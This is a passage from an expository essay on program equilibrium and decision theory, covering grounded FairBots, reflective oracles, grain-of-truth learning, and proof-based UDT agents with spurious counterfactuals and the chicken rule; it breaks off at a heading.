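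This rules out full cooperation among the pirates for all such programs. Let t be the latest step that pirate 1 reaches with probability at least 3/4, and let pirate 1 defect from that step on. The other two can't punish this by defecting, because pirate 1 would still get at least 3/4 × 14 = 10.5. To punish it, both have to hire lawyers.

Suppose pirate 3 always notices and pirate 2 notices with probability x. An unnoticed defection gains 4 and the lawyers cost 1, so if pirate 1 defects with probability 3/4, deterrence requires 4 × 3/4 × (1 − x) − x ≤ 0. Then x must be at least 3/4, and a higher probability of defecting raises this minimum. Pirate 2 must therefore reach step t + 1 with probability at least 3/4. If pirate 2 now defects from that step on, then by the same calculation pirate 1 must reach step t + 2 with probability at least 3/4. This is impossible, because t was the latest step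 that pirate 1 reaches that often.

Tennenholtz's programs can sustain cooperation among the pirates because they compare source code and don't need to simulate each other to detect defection. Without shared randomness, no method based purely on simulation can match them in every game. It is still not known exactly which payoffs simulation can sustain.

### Slow, endless and naive opponents

*A failed solution to open-source game theory* objects that the grounded FairBot may take a long time to run. A smaller ε gives less away to defectors but makes the chains longer. With ε = 0.001, a defector gets only 0.003, but about 37% of chains would exceed a thousand calls. In the AXRP interview, Oesterheld agrees that these repeated calls are wasteful. He suggests that a clever compiler could recognise the pattern and draw the depth of the chain without making the calls. For two grounded FairBots,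 it could even determine that the answer is always C. The compiler would need to recognise the opponent's code, though, so this works best for familiar opponents.

Even with the random exit, a FairBot whose opponent loops forever on its own will enter the same loop with probability 1 − ε. This does no harm if the rules treat a program that never halts as defecting, because the looping opponent then gets 3ε, the same as any other defector. The rules must treat both players alike, because the opponent would get 3 by looping if they assigned defection to it and cooperation to the FairBot. Cooper and colleagues avoid the issue by leaving payoffs undefined when programs don't halt, and by comparing a player's program only with alternatives that halt. Real competitions need a time limit. Filan describes a tournament that disqualified any program that ran for too long, so a FairBot that entered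 an endless loop there would probably have been disqualified along with its opponent.

Filan also objects that the grounded FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, getting 2 when it could have got 3 by defecting. Oesterheld doubts that this is always a mistake. An opponent might choose at random from a list of programs, where the first always cooperates and each later one cooperates only if you cooperate with the program before it. If you defect against the first program, you gain 1 when you meet it and lose at least 2 when you meet the second.

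Oesterheld's argument depends on who wrote the opponent. He guesses that perhaps 30% of the programs in a tournament do nothing useful, and he would try to exploit those. But he knows of no principled way to do so, because the FairBot would have to determine whether its opponent would still cooperate if the FairBot defected. It can't test this by defecting once, as a player in a repeated game could, because a program in a one-shot game returns only one action. A programmer could add a check for opponents that never read their input, but Oesterheld considers this a trick rather than a solution.

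### Playing against programs that search for proofs

Grounded simulation also has to work against programs that use a different method. One proof-based program, CIMCIC, cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. Suppose it plays a grounded FairBot. If CIMCIC cooperates, the FairBot also cooperates, whether it exits at once or copies CIMCIC's move. This follows directly from the FairBot's code, so CIMCIC finds the proof and both cooperate. There is no regress, because CIMCIC reasons about the FairBot without running it.

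In the 2022 note on compatibility, Oesterheld uses Löb's theorem to show that the grounded FairBot also cooperates with the proof-based FairBot. The proof-based programs in the note can search without limit, so strictly speaking they aren't computer programs. A real program has to stop searching at some point, and a grounded FairBot that simulates it has to wait for the search to finish.

PrudentBot, another proof-based program, is designed to exploit unconditional cooperators. It cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent would cooperate with it and would defect against a program that always defects. The grounded FairBot defects against an always-defecting program only with probability 1 − ε, so a PrudentBot that required certainty would defect against the grounded FairBot. Oesterheld therefore lets PrudentBot accept any probability of at least θ, where θ is no greater than 1 − ε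 (95% when ε = 0.05). With this change, any two of these four programs cooperate and form an equilibrium if ε is no greater than 2/3.

Simulation has an advantage over proof when the opponent is a large neural network, since it may be impossible to prove anything useful about the network's output. Cooper and colleagues suggest that program games could describe language models acting on prompts written by people, with the prompt as the program and the model as its interpreter. A player could simulate an opponent by running the model on the opponent's prompt. If each prompt always made the model run the other first, neither would ever produce an action, but a random exit in either one would end the chain. Oesterheld adds in the AXRP interview that a player might know the prompt but not the model's weights, or might be unable to do much with the weights. The players would then have only partial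 information about each other's programs.

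## Probabilistic fixed points: reflective oracles

A grounded FairBot halts because its programmer gave it a random exit. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) puts the randomness in an oracle that programs consult instead of running each other. In computability theory, an oracle is a black box that answers a query in one step, even if no program could compute the answer.

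The best-known oracle is the halting oracle, which reveals whether any ordinary program halts. A program with a halting oracle can predict every ordinary program, but it can't in general predict another program that also has one, so a halting oracle doesn't stop the regress. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that may query the same oracle.

### The definition

The programs in question output 0 or 1. They can flip coins with any rational bias, and they can query the oracle O. A query is a pair (M, p), where M is a program and p is a rational number from 0 to 1. It asks, roughly, whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than p. The oracle is reflective if it meets two conditions for every M that halts with probability 1:

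- If M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, then O(M, p) = 1 with certainty.
- If M outputs 1 with probability less than p, then O(M, p) = 0 with certainty.

When the probability is exactly p, the oracle may return either answer or choose between them at random with any bias. Its random answers to separate queries are independent, even when a program repeats the same query. M's behaviour may depend on O, so the definition is a consistency condition on O's answers and doesn't provide a way to compute them.

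We can now solve the equations a = b and b = not-a. Let 1 stand for cooperation, and define a copier A and a contrarian B:

```
A = O(B, 1/2)
B = 1 - O(A, 1/2)
```

Each program makes one query and halts. Let a and b be their probabilities of outputting 1. If b is above 1/2, the oracle must return 1 to A, so a = 1. It must then return 1 to B, which makes B output 0 and contradicts the assumption. If b is below 1/2, the same reasoning gives a = 0, and B always outputs 1, again a contradiction. So b = 1/2. The oracle's answer about A must therefore be random, which the definition permits only if a = 1/2. Both programs therefore cooperate with probability 1/2, whichever reflective oracle they use.

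OppositeBot's trick fails because each query returns a single random bit rather than the probability used to generate it. B could repeat its query a thousand times and do the opposite of the majority answer, but its chance of cooperating would still vary smoothly with the oracle's answer probability, and the diagonal argument needs a sudden switch.

### Why such an oracle exists

The program L = 1 − O(L, 1/2) outputs the opposite of what the oracle reports about it. Suppose we guess that L outputs 1 with probability e, and the oracle answers accordingly. If e is below 1/2, the oracle returns 0 and L outputs 1, while if e is above 1/2, L outputs 0. The guess is consistent if the resulting probability that L outputs 1 equals e, so on a graph of that probability against e, we need a point on the diagonal. The graph jumps from 1 to 0 at e = 1/2, but at exactly 1/2 the oracle may return 1 with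 any probability, so every result from 0 to 1 is possible. These results form a vertical line that fills the gap and crosses the diagonal at 1/2.

Kakutani's fixed-point theorem generalises this to maps that send each point of a compact convex set to a subset of that set. If each of these subsets is non-empty and convex, and the graph of the map is closed (it contains all its limit points), then some point belongs to the subset it is sent to. There are infinitely many programs, so Fallenstein and colleagues use Ky Fan's infinite-dimensional version.

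In their proof, a point is a complete list of guesses. For every query it contains a number query(M, p), the probability that the oracle returns 1. For every program it contains a number eval(M), the probability that M outputs 1. The map sends this list to all its acceptable revisions. The revised query(M, p) is 1 if eval(M) is above p, 0 if it is below p, and anything from 0 to 1 if they are equal. The revised eval(M) depends on the first step that M takes:

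- If M halts, the new value is its output.
- If M performs an ordinary step and becomes N, the new value is eval(N).
- If M flips a coin, the new value is the average of eval over the two resulting programs, weighted by the coin's bias.
- If M queries the oracle about (M′, p), the new value is a similar average, weighted by query(M′, p).

Each revision involves only one step of evaluation, so the map is well defined even when programs query the oracle about each other in a circle. The free choice of query values at the boundary makes the map's graph closed, as the vertical line did for L. By Kakutani's theorem, some list is therefore one of its own revisions, and the query values in that list define a reflective oracle.

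For a program M that may not halt, the fixed point only ensures that eval(M) lies between the probability that M outputs 1 and the probability that it does not output 0. Two CopyBots that run each other directly still never halt, so these bounds are 0 and 1, and the oracle may report any probability for them. To benefit from the oracle, the programs have to query it instead of running each other.

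### From expected utility to Nash equilibrium

An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions, 0 and 1. Let W(a) be a program that simulates the world when the agent takes action a, and let u assign each outcome a utility from 0 to 1. The world may contain other agents of the same kind, so running W to find the better action could restart the regress. The agent instead writes down a program E that outputs 1 with probability

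(u(W(1)) − u(W(0)) + 1)/2,

averaged over any randomness in W, and takes the action O(E, 1/2). If action 1 has the higher expected utility, E's probability of outputting 1 is above 1/2, so the oracle returns 1. If action 0 is better, the oracle returns 0. In a tie, either answer is fine. Suppose action 0 pays $20 and action 1 pays $15, with utilities 1 and 0.75. Then E outputs 1 with probability 0.375, and the agent takes the $20. It never runs E, and its single query always ends, so other agents can safely include it in their own models of the world.

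In Matching Pennies, let 1 stand for heads, and suppose the row and column players show heads with probabilities s and t. The row player wants a match, so heads is worth t to them and tails is worth 1 − t. The row player's E therefore outputs 1 with probability (t − (1 − t) + 1)/2 = t. A similar calculation gives 1 − s for the column player. This makes the row player our copier and the column player our contrarian, so both show heads with probability 1/2, which is the game's only Nash equilibrium. The randomness comes from the oracle's answers, since neither agent flips a coin to choose its action.

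Fallenstein and colleagues prove that **agents of this kind play a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle is reflective on the queries they make**. This follows because a reflective oracle gives an action positive probability only if that action is a best reply to what the others do, which is the condition that defines a Nash equilibrium.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma these agents defect, even against an exact copy. With payoffs rescaled to run from 0 to 1, cooperating always yields 1/4 less than defecting. If 1 stands for cooperation, E again outputs 1 with probability 0.375, so the oracle returns 0 and the agent defects. The oracle removes the regress, but the agent still follows causal decision theory, because W(a) varies the agent's own action while leaving the opponent's program unchanged, and so doesn't treat a copy's choice as depending on the agent's.

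### The choice of oracle

Many oracles can satisfy the definition. If a second copier replaces the contrarian, so that A = O(B, 1/2) and B = O(A, 1/2), there are three consistent solutions: both programs always cooperate, both always defect, or each cooperates with probability 1/2. With the payoffs used throughout, each player gets 2, 0 or an average of 1, respectively.

The same thing happens to agents that maximise utility. Suppose that when two cars meet at the narrow bridge, the first to cross gets 1 and the second gets 1/2, but both get 0 if both go or both wait. There are two equilibria in which one car goes and the other waits. In a third, each car goes with probability 2/3 and gets only 1/3 on average, which is less than the waiting car gets in the other two. Fallenstein and colleagues show that every Nash equilibrium has a reflective oracle that produces it. The oracle can treat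 the two cars differently because each agent's program specifies which car it controls. If both cars made exactly the same query, the oracle would answer both with the same probabilities, and only the third equilibrium would remain.

The construction therefore explains how players can predict each other consistently, but the oracle already determines which equilibrium they play. They agree on that equilibrium because they all use the same oracle.

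### How far a computer can approximate one

No program can compute a reflective oracle's answer probabilities, even to within 1/3. If one could, a program like OppositeBot could calculate the probability for the query about itself, instead of making the query, and output the less likely answer. Its output would be certain, so the oracle would have to give the matching answer with probability 1. An estimate within 1/3 would be accurate enough to identify that answer, so the program would output the opposite, which is a contradiction.

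Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) proved in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that at least one reflective oracle is limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce an endless series of guesses that converge to the right answer, although nobody can tell in general when a guess is close enough. The evaluator with fuel was better in this respect because its answers never changed once they appeared.

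Their algorithm searches through partial oracles. A partial oracle of level k covers the first k queries on a fixed list, with answer probabilities rounded to multiples of 1/2ᵏ. The algorithm tests a partial oracle by running the programs in those queries for k steps and checking whether the results already violate the definition. If the partial oracle passes, the algorithm tries to extend it to the next level, and it backtracks when every extension fails. Since a reflective oracle exists, some path through the levels never fails. Each level has only finitely many candidates (9³ = 729 at level 3), so the algorithm's choice at each level eventually stops changing.

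The problem is easier for a finite set of n programs that ask only about each other and make at most B queries each. Fallenstein and colleagues construct an ordinary game with n(2B + 1) players whose Nash equilibria give consistent answers for all the programs, so any method for finding equilibria will find the part of the oracle that these programs need. For the single liar L, the game has three players.

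### Learning to predict each other

So far each agent has had the others' source code. Kalai and Lehrer proved in 1993 that play in an infinitely repeated game can come close to an approximate Nash equilibrium even when the players lack this code. Each player starts with a probability distribution over the strategies the others might use, updates it by Bayes' rule, and plays a best reply. Their play eventually gets this close if each player's initial distribution gives the others' actual strategies any positive probability, a condition Kalai and Lehrer call a grain of truth.

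The condition is hard to meet. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose every possible strategy is to cooperate until round t or until the opponent defects, whichever comes first, and then defect forever. A player who expects one of these strategies will also do best with one of them, so two such players have a grain of truth. If we add tit for tat, the best reply may no longer be on the list. Adding that reply changes the other player's beliefs and therefore their best reply, which may not be on the list either. We need a class of strategies that already contains the best replies to beliefs about the class.

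Leike and colleagues use the class of strategies that programs can carry out with a given reflective oracle. The programs can be listed, so a player can give each one a positive probability. The oracle fills in the probabilities for programs that don't halt, so every program counts as a strategy. Another program in the class can estimate each action's value by averaging over the whole list, since discounting makes distant rewards negligible. It then uses a query like the one about E to compare two actions. The Bayesian player is therefore one of the programs on its own list.

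The 2016 paper claimed that Kalai and Lehrer's result followed immediately. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) reports that the earlier paper neither formulated nor proved this solution fully correctly. Leike and Taylor co-wrote both papers. The new proof explicitly constructs the missing class of strategies, including one that can represent a player's beliefs about all the other players. It also no longer requires players to know that their opponents are Bayesian.

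The result has to be consistent with several impossibility theorems. For example, Foster and Young add a small random real number to each payoff. In Matching Pennies, the two actions then almost never have exactly equal value, so rational players don't randomise and can't learn to predict each other. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their countable class does not allow arbitrary real perturbations, and that the oracle can produce exact ties through the probabilities it assigns to programs that never halt. I find this reply formally adequate, but I'm a little uncomfortable that it relies on the part of the oracle that the definition leaves arbitrary.

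Players who don't know the rules of the game can keep playing suboptimally even with a grain of truth. Leike and colleagues describe two players of Matching Pennies, one repeating heads, heads, tails and the other always showing heads. They win 2/3 and 1/3 of the rounds. Both could do better, but each starts with a strong belief that any deviation will lead to zero reward forever, so neither ever deviates. Thompson sampling avoids this problem. A player draws one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, acts optimally for that hypothesis for a while, and then draws again. Players who do this converge to approximate equilibria in any computable game.

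All these results assume that everyone uses the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues admit this is hard to justify for people, but speculate that it might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind.

### Agents that predict themselves

An agent can also be uncertain about its own future actions. Wyeth and colleagues show that a reflective oracle gives such an agent consistent beliefs about its own strategy, so it can evaluate an action by predicting its later choices instead of planning them. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends this to an agent whose beliefs are about whole universes that include it, so its own action can be evidence about what similar agents will do. Such an agent reasons as evidential decision theory recommends, and can cooperate with a copy of itself.

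In one of their examples, two identical agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly, each caring only about the current round. Each gives probability α to the hypothesis that the other is an exact copy, and the rest to opponents who choose independently. Their moves always match, which favours the copy hypothesis. Suppose they begin by defecting, and let m be the probability of endless defection if the opponent is independent. As they go on defecting, their confidence in the copy hypothesis rises towards

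α / (α + (1 − α)m).

With the payoffs used throughout, cooperating is better when this confidence exceeds 1/3. The agents therefore switch to permanent cooperation if α is greater than m/(2 + m), and defect forever if α is less. If m is 1/4, the threshold for α is 1/9.

The same calculation can lead a causal agent to cooperate if it believes that its environment copies its moves. Meulemans and colleagues point out that this belief is false, since the opponent is a separate agent. They defend a high α for the evidential agent on grounds of simplicity, because a universe with two identical agents has a shorter description than one with two different agents.

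They also define an "embedded equilibrium". Mutual cooperation between copies is an embedded equilibrium, although it is not a Nash equilibrium. The definition takes as input a distribution specifying how the players' choices vary together. If defection by one copy goes with defection by the other, cooperation is stable. If the choices vary independently, the Nash equilibria are embedded equilibria too. As with Newcomb's problem in Coq, the disputed assumption, here about how the copies' choices are related, is part of the definition.

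To give these agents a grain of truth, Meulemans and colleagues offer a second kind of oracle, the Reflective Universal Inductor. A program submits a string of past actions and observations, coded as bits, to test whether the next bit will be 1 with probability greater than p. The prediction is a weighted average over all programs of a restricted kind, which may also query the inductor. A reflective oracle arbitrarily assigns the probability that a program never halts to 0 or 1, whereas the inductor leaves it out. The trade-off is that all agents must start with the same prior and can make only a limited number of queries per action. They can plan any fixed number of steps ahead, but not over an infinite future.

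## Agents that prove what would follow from each of their actions

The reflective-oracle agents that maximise utility treat an exact copy's choice as fixed, so they defect against it. An agent could instead assume that its program returns a certain action and work out what it can prove about the world from that assumption. If the world contains another copy of the program, the assumption applies to that copy too. This is one way to make updateless decision theory (UDT) precise.

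### Newcomb's problem by proof

Vladimir Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of "could" could look like*, represents the world as a program that takes no input, calls the agent's program and returns a utility. The agent has the source code of both programs. Newcomb's problem then looks like this, where 1 means taking the opaque box alone and 2 means taking both:

```
def world():
    box1 = 1000
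    box2 = 0 if agent() == 2 else 1000000
    return box2 + (box1 if agent() == 2 else 0)
```

The first call to `agent()` is the prediction and the second is the actual choice. Slepnev's agent searches every formal proof up to a fixed length for theorems of the form "agent() = a implies world() = u". When the search ends, it returns the a from the theorem with the highest u.

If agent() = 1, the test `agent() == 2` fails in both places, so `box2` is 1,000,000 and the last line returns 1,000,000. If agent() = 2, `box2` is 0 and the last line returns 1,000. The agent finds both of these short proofs, compares the utilities and takes one box.

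Neither proof depends on how `agent` works. If the agent ran `world()` to see what it returns, it would call itself and never finish, as two CopyBots do. The proof search always finishes, because there are only finitely many proofs below the limit.

A commenter pointed out that the agent could get the same answer by replacing each call to `agent()` with a constant and running the result. Slepnev conceded this, but the predictor might instead call `agent2()`, a differently written program that always returns the same output as `agent()`. Replacing the calls to `agent()` would miss the calls to `agent2()`, whereas a proof can use the equivalence of the two programs. In the Coq version of the problem, people disagreed about whether to keep the hypothesis `copy = agent` when considering other choices. Slepnev's agent keeps the hypothesis whenever it can prove it. In a Prisoner's Dilemma against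 a copy, it therefore proves that cooperating yields 2 and defecting yields 0, and it cooperates.

The agent takes one box, so "agent() = 2" is false, and in logic a false statement implies every statement. So the odd claim "agent() = 2 implies world() = 5,000,000" is also true. If the agent found a proof of it, it would take both boxes.

Slepnev answers that **the agent makes the winning theorem's premise true by acting on it**. If the theorem about 5,000,000 won, the agent would return 2, and the theorem would then imply that the world returns 5,000,000. The world would actually return 1,000, so the proof system would have proved a falsehood. If the system is sound, this can't happen, and the winning theorem gives the utility that the agent actually gets. This utility is at least 1,000,000, because the search also found the theorem about taking one box. Only taking one box pays that much,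 so the agent takes one box.

The proof system contains a proof that agent() ≠ 2, which is a complete record of the agent's computation. But this record covers the entire search, so it is longer than any proof the search examines. A shorter proof would have to show that the search finds no theorem with a higher utility. The natural way to show this assumes that the proof system is consistent, which the system cannot prove about itself.

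### Five dollars or ten

The agent runs into trouble if it stops searching as soon as it has one theorem for each action. Consider a very easy choice between $5 and $10:

```
def U():
    if A() == 5:
        return 5
    return 10
```

We can write A and U for the values that the two programs return, where A is either 5 or 10. The agent should prove that A = 5 implies U = 5 and that A = 10 implies U = 10. But suppose it could first prove that A ≠ 10. It could then prove that taking $10 leads to nothing at all, as this Lean theorem does:

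```
theorem spurious (A U : Nat) (h : A ≠ 10) :
    A = 10 → U = 0 :=
  fun e => absurd e h
```

The proof is valid, and it works with any number in place of 0. Researchers call a theorem like this a spurious counterfactual. If the agent finds this theorem before the intended one about $10, it compares 5 with 0 and takes $5. This bad choice means that A ≠ 10, which makes the theorem true. The same failure can occur in Newcomb's problem. In *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, Vladimir Nesov (2012) describes a contrived proof system that begins by listing "A = 1 implies U = 0" and "A = 2 implies U = 1,000". An agent that acts on these statements takes both boxes, which makes both statements true.

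So far this shows only that the mistake would be consistent. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with known search order*, shows how it can actually happen. His agent has a list of possible utilities for each action. It goes through each list in order and records the first u for which PA proves "A = a implies U = u". A halting oracle tells it whether each proof exists. Suppose the list for $5 starts with 5 and the list for $10 starts with 0. We can then reason within PA:

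1. The world's code shows that A = 5 implies U = 5, so the agent records 5 for taking $5.
2. Suppose PA proves that A = 5. Then it also proves that A ≠ 10, and therefore that A = 10 implies U = 0.
3. The list for $10 starts with 0, so the agent records 0 for taking $10.
4. Since 5 is more than 0, the agent takes $5.

PA therefore proves that if A = 5 is provable in PA, then A = 5. By Löb's theorem, whenever PA proves "if φ is provable in PA, then φ", it also proves φ. So PA proves that A = 5, and since PA is sound, the agent takes $5.

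Steps 1 and 3 use facts about the order of the search. By Benson-Tilsen's theorem for two actions with no ties, the agent takes the worse action exactly when that action's true utility and the first entry on its list are both greater than the first entry on the better action's list. Here the worse action's utility and first entry are both 5, and the better action's list starts with 0. If the better action's list started with 7, the agent would take the $10, although neither action pays 7.

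Slepnev (2012) gives another example in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* and credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the problem. The agent receives a proof from a separate program and acts on it if it is valid. Let X be the statement "if A = 5 then U = 5, and if A ≠ 5 then U is at most 5". The separate program searches for a proof of X. If X is provable, the program finds the proof, the agent takes $5, and both parts of X are true. By Löb's theorem, X is provable, so the agent takes $5 after correctly checking a valid proof.

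That program was designed to mislead, but Slepnev warns that a similar failure could happen by accident. Suppose the world performs a long calculation before it returns the 10. A proof that taking the $10 yields 10 must follow the calculation, while the spurious argument for $5 can ignore it and stay short. A search that begins with the actions likely to have short proofs might then find the spurious argument first. If the long calculation returned 0 instead of 10, the same argument would lead the agent to the right choice.

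The problem comes from comparing actions. *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism* (Fallenstein, 2013) contrasts maximisers with agents that only want a good enough result, such as at least $7. Such an agent only needs to prove that the action it takes yields at least $7. A sound system can't contain a spurious proof that taking $5 does so, because the agent would act on it and get only $5. But the problem returns for an agent that takes a default action unless it proves another action is better. If the default is to take $10, a spurious proof that doing so yields $1 can make the agent take $5 instead. The statement "if the agent takes $10, it gets $1" is then true because the agent doesn't take $10.

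### Searching longer

Slepnev's 2010 agent avoids the trap by searching all proofs up to a length limit before it acts. It may find a spurious theorem that A = 10 implies U = 0, but if it also finds the intended theorem, that A = 10 implies U = 10, it uses the higher figure. If the proof of the intended theorem exceeds the limit, the highest utility the agent finds is 5, and it takes the $5. Slepnev later objected that the limit is an arbitrary constant that can't be derived from the world's program alone.

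*A simple approach to 5-and-10* suggests a similar exhaustive search. The agent finds every function f for which it can prove U = f(A). For each action, it takes the highest value that any of these functions gives, and it chooses the action for which this value is highest. One of the functions is the true one, which gives 5 for taking $5 and 10 for taking $10. Another function could mislead the agent into taking $5 only if it gave at least 10 for that action. The agent would then take $5, and U = f(A) would require U to be at least 10, but taking $5 gives only 5.

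The post leaves open whether the problem comes back if the search has a length limit. I think the same argument partly answers this. A limited search is safe whenever it is long enough to find the true function, but it is hard to know how long that is.

Nesov has the agent go through proofs in order of length, with a safeguard against spurious ones. If the intended proofs have length at most L, the agent first looks for a proof, up to slightly longer than 2L, that it won't take some action. If it finds one, it takes that action. A sound system can't contain such a proof, since the agent would make its conclusion false. This rules out a spurious proof of length at most L that A = 10 implies U = 0. Together with the intended theorem that A = 10 implies U = 10, that proof would give a contradiction from A = 10, and so a proof that A ≠ 10 at most slightly longer than 2L.

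The programmer still has to know L. One commenter added that extending the safeguard changes the agent's code, which might make the intended proofs longer. Nesov agreed that this could happen, although it doesn't in Newcomb's problem, where the intended proofs don't depend on the agent's code.

In *A model of UDT without proof limits* (2012), Slepnev has the agent work out its own limit on proof length. The agent searches until it has proved at least one theorem for each action. If L is the length of the longest of these proofs, it then looks for proofs shorter than 10ᴸ that it won't take some action. If it finds one, it takes that action. Otherwise it takes the action whose theorem gives the highest utility. If the first search had found a spurious proof about $10, the second would be long enough to find the intended proof and combine the two into a proof that A ≠ 10. The agent would then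 take the $10, making that theorem false and the proof system unsound.

This agent always chooses correctly in simple problems, but it is far too slow to run in practice. If L is 100 symbols, it has to consider proofs of up to 10¹⁰⁰ symbols. It can also fail if a spurious proof is exponentially shorter than the intended one. Slepnev thought someone could probably construct such a problem, but he had not found one.

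### Taking any action you prove you won't take

With a halting oracle, the agent can check for proofs of every length at once. A program that searches for a proof of some statement halts exactly when the proof exists, so the oracle can report whether it does. Slepnev (2011) describes the resulting agent in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, crediting the basic idea to Nesov and himself:

1. If PA proves that A ≠ a for some action a, return a.
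2. Otherwise, for each action a, find a utility u such that PA proves "A = a implies U = u". If some action has no such theorem, give up.
3. Return the action with the highest utility found.

Slepnev calls the first step "playing chicken with the universe", and people often call it the chicken rule. If PA is sound, the agent never acts on the rule, because doing so would make one of PA's theorems false. But the rule guarantees that PA can't prove that the agent will reject any particular action.

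The proof that this agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem has two parts. First, PA proves the intended theorems, that one box yields 1,000,000 and both boxes yield 1,000, from the world's code alone. Second, PA proves no other utility for either action. If it proved that one box yields 42, it could combine this with the intended theorem to prove A ≠ 1. The chicken rule would then make the agent return 1, so PA would be unsound. The agent therefore has only two theorems to compare, and it takes one box. By the same argument, it takes the $10.

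In general, this agent takes whichever action PA proves is best, if there is one. The argument takes only a few lines, but even stating it in a proof assistant would require a formal definition of provability in PA, because the agent's action depends on which proofs exist.

Benson-Tilsen shows that his agents need something like the chicken rule. If utilities have no upper limit, the only search order that guarantees the best action in every world starts each action's list with ∞, a formal value higher than any real utility. If PA proved that A ≠ a, it would also prove that a yields ∞. The agent would record this and take an action marked ∞, contradicting what PA had proved about that action. With any other order, the list for some action a starts with a finite number. If another action yields more than that number, the agent will never take a, however much a yields.

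But Benson-Tilsen finds the rule unappealing, since the agent seems to deliberately sabotage its self-knowledge. He also says it's unclear whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the rule.

The agent also needs a theorem about every action, and it may not get one if the world contains other agents that reason differently. Slepnev said he had no good account of a Prisoner's Dilemma with unequal payoffs. Newcomb's problem is also hard when the predictor has much less computing power than the agent. The agent can simulate the predictor and prove what is in the opaque box, so it takes both boxes. A competent predictor will expect this and leave the opaque box empty. Nesov suggested that the agent should also take both boxes if it proves that the predictor expects it to take one. This would stop the agent from proving the prediction too early, and might let a weak predictor reason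 about the agent. He left the proof as an open problem.

*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a stranger failure. Action 1 yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't, while action 2 yields 5. The agent takes action 1 if PA proves that doing so yields 10, and otherwise takes action 2. We normally assume that PA is consistent, so action 1 looks better.

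Suppose the agent takes action 1. Then PA proves that A = 1 implies U = 10, and therefore that A = 1 implies PA is consistent. PA can also verify that this proof exists, so it proves that A = 1. PA therefore proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, only an inconsistent system can do that, so PA is inconsistent and action 1 yields 0. This argument can be written as a proof in PA, so PA proves that A = 1 implies U = 0. The agent takes action 2 and gets 5.

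Adding the chicken rule makes no difference. If PA proved that A ≠ 1, the rule would make the agent take action 1. PA could prove that too, so it would again be inconsistent. Action 1 therefore still provably yields 0. This theorem isn't spurious in the earlier sense, because a consistent PA doesn't refute its premise. It still seems the wrong answer to what would happen if the agent took action 1, because PA proves that the agent takes action 1 only if PA is inconsistent, and we wanted to ask about a world where PA is consistent.

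### Reasoning from impossible suppositions

A deterministic program returns only one action, so supposing that it returns another means supposing something logically impossible. Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible premise a counterpossible. Some counterpossibles seem sensible. For example, if computers could quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check (P = NP), much of the internet's encryption would fail. This claim would still seem reasonable if someone proved that P ≠ NP, even though in formal logic every claim would then follow from P = NP.

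Soares and Fallenstein's *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* compares two ways of handling such suppositions. One uses a graph of causes and effects. In causal decision theory, we can cut the links leading into the agent's action, set the action to a, and follow the consequences. For a Prisoner's Dilemma between copies, Soares and Fallenstein add a node for the algorithm that both players run, with links to both actions. Setting the algorithm's output to "cooperate" then makes both players cooperate.

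They find two obstacles. Nobody has a general method for drawing the graph from a description of the world. Such a method would have to recognise exact copies of an algorithm, which is the easiest case, and also the same algorithm written in another programming language or in deliberately obscure code. If the opponent does what you do 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise, then with the payoffs used throughout, cooperating is worth 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.4 and defecting is worth 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. The graph should show that the opponent's action depends partly on your algorithm and partly on chance, but it isn't clear how a procedure would discover this.

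The other obstacle is deciding how a change to one algorithm should affect the rest of the graph. A change to your algorithm should clearly affect a program that copies you 80% of the time, but it is harder to say whether it should affect a program that relies on a rough model of you, or one whose output only correlates with yours.

Their alternative is a proof search, which needs no graph because a proof about the world's code automatically covers every place where the agent's algorithm matters. The procedure considers the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it goes through the actions and returns the first one for which PA proves "A = a implies this outcome". Against a copy in the Prisoner's Dilemma, it finds no proof that either action yields 3. It then finds a proof that cooperating yields 2, so it cooperates.

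Starting with the best outcome has the same effect as the chicken rule. If PA proved that the agent won't take some action, it would also prove that this action leads to the best outcome. The procedure would then return that action, which is impossible if PA is sound, or another action that PA proves leads to the best outcome. So a spurious proof doesn't make the agent accept a worse outcome.

This protection works only when the agent analyses its own choice. Suppose we use the procedure to decide what another program should do, where High yields 3, Med yields 2 and Low yields 1, and the program always returns Low. PA easily proves that the program doesn't return Med, so it also proves that if the program returns Med, the outcome is 3. If the procedure considers Med before High, it recommends Med. Soares and Fallenstein accept the halting oracle because they want to define a good decision,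 not to write a practical program. This error troubles them more, and they doubt that logical implication is the right way to express what would happen.

The procedure also works only when outcomes are certain. In a world with chance events, an agent would want to calculate the expected utility given that A = a, which requires dividing by the probability that A = a. If the agent knows it won't take a, that probability is 0 and the expected utility is undefined. One could extend the chicken rule so that the agent takes any action to which it assigns probability 0. But Benson-Tilsen warns that in one framework for assigning probabilities to logical statements, this may only raise the probability to an infinitesimal.

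Judging the probabilities by their accuracy doesn't solve the problem either. A commenter on Slepnev's 2010 post imagined a world where action 1 gives a payoff of 1,000 and action 2 gives a payoff of 5. Suppose the agent assigns 99% probability to the claims that action 1 implies a payoff of 1 and that action 2 implies a payoff of 5. It takes action 2 and gets 5, so both implications are true, the first only because the agent didn't take action 1.

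## How Löb's theorem lets two proof-searching agents cooperate

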